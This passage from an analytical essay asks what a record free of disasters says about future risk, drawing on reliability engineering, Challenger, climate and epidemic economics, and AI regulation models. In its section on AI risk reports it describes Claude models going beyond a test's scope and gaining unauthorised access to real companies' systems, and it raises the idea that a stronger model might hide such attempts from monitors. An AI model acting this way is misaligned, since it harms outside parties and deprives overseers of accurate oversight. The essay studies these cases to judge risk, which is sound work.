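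| Belief about the threshold | Risk of the next 10 units, starting from 0 | Starting from 60 | Starting from 90 | Chance of reaching 60 safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | 10% | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Constant risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Falling risk | 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 60% |

Reaching 60 safely is weak evidence that the risk is falling. Someone who began by giving each of the three beliefs a one-third chance would now give them 26%, 35% and 39%, and would put the risk of the next step at about 12%.

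A safe record is no help in choosing between two beliefs that agree about every step so far and disagree only about later ones. Someone might accept the constant risk up to 60 but be certain that the threshold lies below 65. The record fits her view as well as it fits the view that the risk will stay at 10%. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the shelf, such as what it is made of.

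### The limits of testing

Safety engineers have studied the simpler case, in which the system and its use stay the same, and found that even there a clean record proves less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

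t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failure. To be 99% sure of a year without failure, engineers would need to have already watched it run for 99 years without one.

Some reliability requirements are too strict for such testing to verify. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that they began their work because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of faultless running, or 340,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of how reliability improves as programmers remove faults, and concluded that combining them would help, but not enough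 to demonstrate such a low failure probability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

The risk estimate from their formula also depends heavily on the unit used to measure experience. Suppose a developer has released 20 versions of a program without a disaster, each using twice as much computing power as the one before. If we measure experience in releases, Laplace's rule puts the risk of the next one at 1 in 22. But the next release will use about as much computing power as all the earlier ones combined, so if we measure experience in computing power, the risk is 50%. The record provides no reason to prefer either unit.

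Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If there were some deaths, estimating the true rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Any company would change its software many times before then, and the miles driven before each change might no longer count.

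### Carrying confidence forward

Engineers still put new aircraft into service without millions of test flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that when regulators certify an aircraft type, they need confidence only in its first six months or so of service, when few aircraft will be flying, rather than in its whole working life. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a larger fleet for the next six, and so on. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini later worked out the mathematics of this "bootstrapping" for self-driving cars. The method relies on each safety claim covering only a limited future period, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls a "confidence horizon".

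Suppose engineers are 90% sure before any test flight that a plane's software has no dangerous fault. They don't know how often such a fault would cause a failure, so for each period ahead they assume the frequency that makes a failure most likely. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk of a failure in the next 1,000 is at most 2.6%. A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one probably won't show up in the next 1,000 flights. For the next 10,000 flights, the limit is 7.3%. After 2,000 safe flights, the limit for the next 2,000 is again 2.6%.

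This works because the engineers had good reasons for confidence before the first flight and the software stays the same. If the conditions or the system change, they also need a reason to think the change has not made things worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a self-driving car's record in winter should count in summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. For each season, she is also 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. To find how confident she can be that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer, she uses the least favourable starting belief that fits these judgments.

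After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be 84.4% sure. Another 1,000 from the previous winter raise this to only 89.9%, and replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would make little difference, because its relevance to summer depends entirely on her judgment that summer is no worse, which winter driving cannot test.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car itself the same and left changes to its software for later work. Strigini and others had already studied that problem in 2020, for cases where engineers think the new system is better than the old one. They too combined the old system's record with an assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement. This confidence has to come from evidence about the new system, since the old system's record alone cannot show that the new one is at least as safe.

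### Near misses

A record without disasters may still include near misses, which can show where the danger is. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th mission, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The 24 safe missions before the Challenger accident gave little evidence about who was right, because such a run was almost certain if the managers were right and still had a 79% chance if the engineers were.

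The O-rings provided much better evidence. Seven of the 24 flights returned with heat damage or soot at the seals. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that managers had compared only the flights with damage before the launch, and these showed no clear link between damage and temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

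None of the seven damaged flights ended in disaster, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 9 chance that the next one will. The same rule gives an 83% chance of damage on a cold flight and 18% on a warm one. Multiplying each of these by 1 in 9 gives a rough estimate of the risk of disaster, about 9% for a cold flight and 2% for a warm one. Ignoring the damage and counting only the 24 safe missions gives 4% for either. Even 9% was probably too low for *Challenger*, because the air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), which was 15°F below any earlier launch and so outside the range of the record.

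People can also treat a near miss as evidence of safety because nothing terrible happened. On one flight, heat eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and some officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. He called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong" and compared the success of the earlier flights to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

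Near misses are most informative when people know how small events relate to large ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with their size, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs without having seen one. The essay argues that no class of past events resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough to support such an estimate, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. The same objection applies to deriving a very low probability from the fact that AI hasn't caused human extinction yet.

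### Records that only survivors can read

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people will therefore underestimate such dangers if they rely on the historical record. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster strikes half of all habitable planets before intelligent life appears, and that 90% of the time it prevents such life from ever appearing. Of 100 planets, 50 escape the disaster, 45 suffer it and remain empty, and 5 suffer it and recover. Intelligent beings then live on 55 planets, and only 5 of those, or 9%, have the disaster in their past, although the true chance was 50%. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance that it leaves no observers, the share of observers who find it in their past is

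P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

The share falls to zero as Q approaches 1, so the deadliest disasters are the least likely to appear in the record. Ćirković and colleagues call this effect the "anthropic shadow".

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that histories nobody could observe do not bias estimates in this way. Suppose an observer on one of the planets finds no such disaster in its past and wonders whether the chance of one was 50% or 1%. If it was 50%, 50 planets in 100 have observers with a clean record, and if it was 1%, 99 do. Her clean record therefore favours the lower risk by about 2 to 1. If she takes her existence for granted, she counts only inhabited planets. Of these, 91% have a clean record if the risk was high and 99.9% if it was low, so her record favours the lower risk by only 1.1 to 1.

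Thomas's conclusion fits the first calculation. Her existence was not guaranteed, and it was more likely if the planet was safe, so it belongs with the rest of her evidence. By contrast, a journalist who interviews only retired sea captains would hear about safe careers however many ships had sunk, because he could never have met the captains who drowned.

This dispute matters little for accidents like *Challenger*, which left many people alive to investigate. Settling it also would not show how the danger changes as steps get larger, because even if survival counts fully as evidence, it is evidence about the steps people have already taken.

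### Low risk because of limited capabilities

AI developers have to judge new models partly from their experience with older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

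Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

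This kind of reason doesn't carry over to a stronger model. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it attempts one and succeeds. Suppose a family of models would make such an attempt on either 1% or 50% of occasions, and we consider the two rates equally likely. The current model is so limited that only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. After 100 occasions, the chance of a record without catastrophe is 99.9% if the attempt rate is 1% and 95% if it is 50%. Such a record therefore raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 51%.

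Now suppose that the next model has the same tendency to make attempts, but half of them would succeed. The risk per occasion rises from about 0.025% to about 12.5%. The earlier estimate was correct for the weaker model, but it was low because that model's attempts almost always failed. The clean record provides almost no evidence about the tendency to make attempts, because the weaker model would probably have had a clean record whether or not it made them often.

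Developers could learn much more if they could see failed attempts. In the example, 100 occasions without any attempt would practically rule out the more dangerous tendency. This makes near misses valuable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

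Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. This makes the cases harder to interpret as evidence about what a model would do if it knew that its targets were real.

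The four cases also show how easily a record can look cleaner than it is. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which dated from January and was found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A stronger model might also be better at hiding its attempts, so a drop in visible attempts might not mean that it made fewer.

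The assessor of the self-driving car could use its winter record because she had reason to think that summer was no more dangerous. Developers of a stronger model would need a similar reason to think that its tendencies are no worse and that better safeguards match any greater ability to cause harm. An earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, extended its conclusion to future models, but only within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

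Models are now outgrowing such limits quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the length of task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would mean tenfold growth in a year. They also find that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so developers may not know when a model has outgrown an earlier assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is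 hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months.

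## Unknown thresholds and delayed catastrophes

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a disaster can appear years after it is triggered. Economists have studied this problem for stocks, quantities that build up over time, such as the carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Letting a stock grow brings benefits, but growth past some unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe. Someone has to decide how high to let the stock go and whether to bring it down again.

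### When the catastrophe comes at once

Suppose a power company is filling a reservoir below an unstable hillside. Each extra metre of water is worth $1 million, the present value of all the electricity it would ever produce. Above 80 metres, the water would flood farmland worth more than the extra electricity, so the company would stop there even if the hillside were stable. The hillside will slide into the reservoir if the water reaches a certain level, which engineers think is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres. A landslide would permanently end electricity production and cost the company another $20 million.

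If the company knew the level that would trigger a landslide, it would fill the reservoir to just below it, whether the landslide would cost $20 million or $2 billion. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, prove a similar result for a coastal town whose groundwater pumping could let seawater into its wells. If the town's managers know the critical water level, they never cross it, so the size of the damage doesn't affect the best policy.

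The size of the damage does matter if the threshold is unknown. Suppose for now that a landslide would follow at once. When the water has safely reached Q metres, the next metre has a chance of 1/(100 − Q) of causing a landslide, which would cost Q + 20 million dollars. The company should stop when the gain from another metre equals the expected loss:

1 = (Q + 20) / (100 − Q)

This gives 40 metres. If the additional cost were $60 million instead of $20 million, the company should stop at 20 metres.

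Now suppose the company buys a reservoir where the water already stands at 60 metres. Raising it another metre would bring in $1 million but carry a 1 in 40 chance of an $80 million loss, which is an expected loss of $2 million. Lowering it by a metre would give up $1 million and make the hillside no safer, because the hillside has already withstood 60 metres. The company should therefore leave the water where it is. The same is true at any level between 40 and 80 metres. If the water is below 40 metres, the company should raise it to 40, and if it is above 80, the company should lower it to 80.

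Tsur and Zemel found such a range for the use of natural resources that threatens a species with extinction in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (1994), and extended the result to greenhouse gases in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996). Within the range, emissions should equal the amount that nature removes, which keeps the stock constant. Two otherwise identical reservoirs, or planets, can therefore have different best levels if one has already gone further than the other.

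The range exists because only an untried level can cause harm. If heavy rain could also set off a landslide, and did so more easily when the reservoir was fuller, lowering the water would reduce the risk. *Endangered aquifers* finds that the best policy then leads to particular levels instead of a range.

### Tipping points and the carbon tax

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch your step*, added an unknown threshold to a model of the climate and the economy. Crossing it abruptly and irreversibly changes how the climate system behaves. The policymaker learns where the threshold might be by watching how the system responds in each period. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax, by an amount that grows over time, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The best path before tipping also depends on what kind of change tipping would cause. Their *Economics of tipping the climate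 dominoes* (2016) extended the analysis to three tipping points that affect one another's probability of being crossed.

In a model by Wiskich, an unknown temperature threshold causes the temperature to stay at its peak for a long time. This resembles the reservoir left at 60 metres, since a temperature already reached carries no new risk of tipping. The best carbon tax, as a share of output, falls before and during the peak, and learning that the climate has not tipped lowers this tax.

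That lesson is safe to rely on only if the effects of crossing a threshold appear quickly. Warming may already have passed the level that will eventually melt the Greenland ice sheet, and nobody would know yet.

### The legacy of past actions

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, distinguish between when an action triggers a catastrophe and when the catastrophe happens. They compare this to a skater on thin ice. After the first crack, she can still turn back towards the shore before the ice breaks, and the closer she gets, the less harm she will suffer. In their model, however, nobody observes when the catastrophe is triggered.

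They define the legacy of the past as the probability that past actions have already set off the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. Earlier models set this probability at one of two extremes. Some assumed that the catastrophe was certainly on its way, so the legacy was 100%. Others, such as those of Tsur and Zemel and of Lemoine and Traeger, assumed that survival proved the threshold had not been crossed, so the legacy was always zero.

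Suppose the company fills its reservoir from 0 to 40 metres at once and then holds it there. It now learns that a landslide would not come immediately. The water would loosen a layer deep in the hillside, and the slide would follow at a rate of 10% a year, or after ten years on average. Let F be the prior chance that the threshold lies below the level tried, λ the rate at which delays end, and t the number of years since the company filled the reservoir. Bayes' rule gives

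legacy = F·e^(−λt) / (1 − F + F·e^(−λt))

The legacy starts at 40%. After ten quiet years it falls to 0.147 / (0.6 + 0.147), or about 20%, and after thirty to 3%.

If the stock rose gradually, each level counts from the date when the stock first reached it. The term F·e^(−λt) then becomes

∫ e^(−λ(t − T(S))) f(S) dS

where f(S) is the prior density of the threshold at S, T(S) is the date when the stock first passed S, and the integral covers all levels tried so far. The same level can therefore carry different risks, depending on how recently the stock reached it.

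| How the water reached 40 metres | Legacy today |
|---|---|
| All at once, just now | 40% |
| By 4 metres a year over the past ten years | 30% |
| All at once, ten years ago | 20% |

If the company waits, it learns about the levels it has tried, but nothing about higher ones. The next table divides the company's belief about the threshold into three parts.

| Quiet years at 40 metres | Threshold below 40 (the legacy) | Between 40 and 50 | Above 50 |
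|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 13% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 16% | 81% |

The last two columns rise together. If the hillside is still sound, another 10 metres would have a one in six chance of loosening it, whether the company has waited a day or thirty years.

### When a larger legacy makes the planner bolder

Delay lowers the present value of a catastrophe's cost. If the discount rate is 5% and the landslide occurs at a rate of 10% a year, its expected present cost is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or two-thirds, of the cost of an immediate slide. The effect of the legacy is less obvious, and Liski and Salanié explain it with two targets.

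QE is the level at which a planner should stop if she knew that nothing had been set off so far. QD is the level she should aim for if she knew that the catastrophe was already on its way. Let G be the value of one more unit if nothing goes wrong, and r the discount rate. D(Q) is the loss from a catastrophe at level Q, D′(Q) is how much one more unit adds to that loss, and h(Q) is the chance per unit of crossing the threshold. The targets solve

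QE: G = λ/(λ + r) × h(Q)·D(Q)

QD: G = λ/(λ + r) × D′(Q)

At QE, the planner worries about causing a catastrophe. At QD, she worries only about making it worse.

For the reservoir, QE is 52 metres. If the hillside were already loose, the additional cost would be $20 million whatever the water level. An extra metre would still produce electricity until the slide and would be worth about $333,000, so the company should keep filling. QD is therefore 80 metres, the same as if there were no danger.

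Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers cases like this, in which QE is below QD and the stock starts low. The planner raises the stock to a level between the two and then holds it there. The stopping rule combines the two conditions, using the legacy π at that date as the weight:

G = λ/(λ + r) × [(1 − π)·h(Q)·D(Q) + π·D′(Q)]

A larger legacy gives more weight to the second term and moves the final level towards QD. If the company can fill the reservoir quickly, its best plan from 40 metres is as follows.

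| Quiet years at 40 metres | Legacy before filling resumes | Best final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 65 metres |
| 10 | 20% | 59 metres |
| 30 | 3% | 55 metres |

The company raises the water highest when it is most worried that the hillside is already loose. Raising the water is then less likely to cause a landslide that would not have happened anyway, so the company may as well have the electricity until the landslide comes. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. At 65 metres, there would be a 65% chance that the company had set off a landslide. In their model of a carbon budget, a large enough legacy even makes unlimited emissions the best choice, if cutting emissions would do little to reduce the damage.

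### When it calls for retreat

Now suppose that a town lies below the dam and that a landslide would push a wave of water onto it. The additional damage would be $3 million for each metre of water in the reservoir at the time, instead of a fixed $20 million. QE falls to about 27 metres, and QD falls to zero, so the company would empty the reservoir if it knew that the hillside was loose.

Just after the water reaches 40 metres, the company doesn't know whether it has triggered a landslide. The legacy, the chance that one is already on its way, is 40%. Each metre of water earns $50,000 a year but adds 0.4 × 0.1 × $3 million = $120,000 a year to the expected damage, so the company should empty the reservoir and wait. If no landslide comes, the legacy falls to one in six after about twelve years. Each metre then earns as much as it adds to the expected damage, so the company can refill the reservoir.

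This plan is worth $8.8 million on average, assuming the company can empty and refill the reservoir quickly. Keeping the water at 40 metres throughout would lose $2.7 million. With an initial legacy of 60%, the company should wait about twenty years.

The second theorem covers cases where QD is below QE. If the planner has already gone beyond QE, as the company has, she eventually returns to the highest level tried but never exceeds it. If she has not yet reached QE, she eventually exceeds her previous highest level and approaches QE. A company that had tried only 20 metres would therefore experiment again later. The theorem excludes cases where it is best to go so far that the catastrophe becomes certain. A larger legacy makes the retreat deeper or longer but does not change the final level.

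Liski and Salanié apply both theorems to an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system. In one simulation, the planner gives priority to production. The final number of infections rises with the legacy and lies between 50 and 110 in the model's units, compared with 300 if the system could not collapse. In another, the planner gives more weight to preventing deaths, and infections have already reached 230. If there is any chance that a collapse is coming, she starts with a complete lockdown, then relaxes it and lets infections return to 230.

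They suggest that such beliefs might explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable. They interpret this as a belief in a high legacy. The example illustrates their idea more than it tests it, because they did not measure what policymakers believed. Believing that nobody can contain a virus is also different from believing that past infections have already doomed the health system.

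### If delays vary or warnings appear

The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that delays end at a constant rate. If every landslide came exactly 20 years after the water loosened the hillside, the legacy would stay at 40% for 20 years and then drop to zero. Ten quiet years would teach the company nothing. If instead half the loosened hillsides slide at a rate of 10% a year and the other half at 1% a year, the legacy after thirty quiet years would be 21% instead of 3%. This is because most of the slow landslides would still be to come.

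A constant rate also simplifies the planner's task, because she needs to know only the current stock, the highest level so far and the legacy. With other kinds of delay, she might need the whole history.

In Liski and Salanié's model, lowering the stock reduces the damage but neither prevents nor postpones a catastrophe already on its way. In some earlier models, a lower stock can postpone it. If draining the reservoir also slowed the slide, the company would have more reason to lower the water, but years without a slide while the reservoir was empty would be less reassuring.

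The model also leaves out warning signs. Suppose the company installs instruments that would detect movement in a loosened hillside at a rate of 20% a year. Ten years with neither an alarm nor a landslide would then reduce the legacy to 3%, which would take thirty quiet years without the instruments. An alarm would also give the company time to lower the water. But the instruments would give no information about untried water levels, so the company would need other evidence for those, such as tests on rock samples from the hillside.

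### Precaution without a way back

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a similar problem where the planner can slow the growth of a stock but never reduce it. Crossing an unknown tipping point raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a fixed level, and nobody notices the crossing. The catastrophe ends all further benefits, so the planner cannot soften it.

In one example, there is a 90% chance that the stock has already passed the tipping point. Otherwise, the tipping point is at 10. A planner who ignored the future would add 2 units a year. A planner who considers the future would start with 0.59 a year if she knew that the tipping point was at 10, but because she thinks the stock has probably already passed the tipping point, she starts with 1.85.

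If she has passed the tipping point, the catastrophe comes after one year on average, so survival is strong evidence that she hasn't. After five years, her belief that she has passed it falls from 90% to about 6%. By then she is adding less each year than if she had known from the start that the tipping point was at 10. Guillouet and Martimort call this the pseudo-learning effect. Good news makes her more cautious because it means she still has something to protect. The same happens in Liski and Salanié's first theorem, where a smaller legacy leads to a lower final level. In their second theorem, the planner relaxes after good news, because her earlier caution was meant to limit the damage from a catastrophe already on its way.

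Caution can also fade away near the highest level at which the tipping point might lie. This happens if a crossing would go unnoticed and the tipping point could be anywhere in the range, because the planner then thinks she has almost certainly passed it. If she would notice a crossing immediately, she is still very careful there, and with the rates in the example she adds only about a tenth of what she would if she ignored the future.

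Guillouet and Martimort leave the study of outside warning signals to later work, but they expect that evidence that the threshold had been crossed would lead the planner to act more boldly. This follows from their model, in which the planner cannot retreat. The company with a town below its dam can retreat, so it would respond to the same evidence by emptying the reservoir.

Hidden crossings may also give governments a reason to adopt fixed limits. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* treats the precautionary principle as a cap on actions that is locked in for a set period. The cap is irrelevant if a crossing becomes known at once, because the decision maker will want to keep to her original plan. If a crossing stays hidden, she may later want to change the plan. One difficulty is that a later decision maker may see the size of the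 stock but not how quickly it grew. For example, she might find the water at 40 metres and not know whether the legacy is 20% or 40%.

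## Regulating a technology whose harms appear in use

Governments often have to decide how fast a new technology may spread before they know how much harm it will do. Some harms show up in laboratory tests, but others appear only after many people have used the technology. Economists have recently built several models of this decision, mostly with AI in mind. Their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of the harms comes from.

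### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster would arrive at a random date and damage every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology had become. Some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Because the date doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, society learns by waiting, and each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming.

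A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from still using it when a disaster strikes. The sectors that a disaster would damage least should therefore adopt it first. In the paper's example, a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and, if it does, comes after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Both technologies start at the same quality, and the old one improves by 2% a year. The table applies the paper's formula to two rates of improvement for the new one.

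| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology, if it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster will occur. After the first couple of decades, adoption should be slower if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology would do more damage and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the new technology produces there.

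Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term more often means a limited trial under a regulator's supervision.

They defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They also accept that society might learn from early adoption, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

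### When knowledge comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the advice can change if we can discover harms only by using the technology. Gans calls this "learning by doing".

His model has two periods. Suppose allowing a technology everywhere brings society a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The discount factor is 0.9. A planner decides what share of possible uses to allow in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance that she finds out by the end of that period equals the share she allowed, so full use is certain to reveal the harm.

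Let μ be the chance that the technology is harmful. If the planner could learn nothing, she would allow it when 1 − 4μ is positive, which means when μ is below 25%. If she can learn from use and withdraw the technology after bad news, allowing it everywhere is worth

(1 − 4μ) + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ

The regulator should allow the technology if μ, the probability that it is harmful, is below 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. At 35%, she expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but the chance to continue with the technology if it proves safe is worth 0.585. With benefit b, damage d and discount factor δ, the cutoff is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the cutoff to 61%, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.

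Now suppose that nobody can withdraw a use once the planner has allowed it. If μ is below about 15%, she should still allow everything at once. Above that, she should allow only a share

x = 1/2 + (1 − 4μ)/(5.4μ)

and extend the technology to all uses in the second period if no harm has appeared. That share is 69% when μ is 20%, and 42% when μ is 28%. Above about 29%, she should allow nothing. The draft puts this upper limit at 33%, the point up to which the planner would still want to expand after a quiet first period. But she also has to compare the whole plan with never starting. At 30%, even the best partial start loses 0.065 on average.

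Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which a laboratory may discover the harm whether or not anyone uses the technology. He summarises how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period relative to no learning.

| How the harm comes to light | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
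| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would allow the technology even without learning, so in the example she puts μ below 25%. The next table gives the share of uses the planner should allow at first, assuming a laboratory would have a 50% chance of finding the harm during the first period.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Through use, reversible | Through use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
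|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible, learning from use speeds up adoption only for a narrow band of pessimists, between 25% and 29%. The general argument for faster adoption therefore depends on being able to withdraw the technology. Gans (2025) still concludes, in the abstract of the published version, that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible.

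The case also depends on what can't be learned in a laboratory. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for products that behave the same way outside, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once widely used. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, adds that some of what a company learns in production may apply only to the system it is using, in which case rapid deployment teaches it less that will help with the next system.

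### Test releases

In Gans's reversible case, the planner allows either full use or none, because half the use gives half the chance of discovering the harm, so a small trial has no advantage. Yet in a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice makes sense if the first few users reveal more than later ones.

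Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make this assumption. Suppose the chance of getting an answer is the square root of the share of people who receive the product, so releasing it to 1% gives a 10% chance and releasing it to 25% gives a 50% chance. Suppose also that the answer settles whether the product is harmful, and that the payoffs are the same as before.

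If the chance of harm is 50%, a full release loses 0.55 on average. The planner should instead release the product to about 5% of people, which gives her a 22.5% chance of an answer and is worth about 0.05. If the chance of harm is 30%, she should still release it to everyone at once, because the expected loss in the first period is small compared with the value of a certain answer.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can reverse a release. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first period counts, so a test has no value. This understates the value of a test that commits only the people who take part. In the example, if test users could never give up the product but everyone else could still refuse it, the planner should release it to about 1.3% of people.

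An unregulated developer releases too much because it bears only part of the harm and may also be more optimistic than society. Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose the regulator thinks a product has a 50% chance of being harmful and will charge the developer 4 per unit if it is. The regulator expects a charge of 2 per unit, which is more than the benefit of 1. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects to pay only 0.4, so it releases the product to everyone.

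The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism. But she can't observe what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage approval process that doesn't require her to know the developer's beliefs. She first allows either a full release or only a test, and after a test she uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release.

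Regulators already use similar arrangements. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes in 2015 so that companies could try financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving cars. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model, and Guerreiro and colleagues count this as a test of the same kind by a developer.

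### Early users who keep reporting

A product can go on producing information long after people adopt it. In Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2024), *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions*, adoption is irreversible, but each user keeps adding to the evidence that everyone can see. With four times as many users, society learns as much in three months as it otherwise would in a year.

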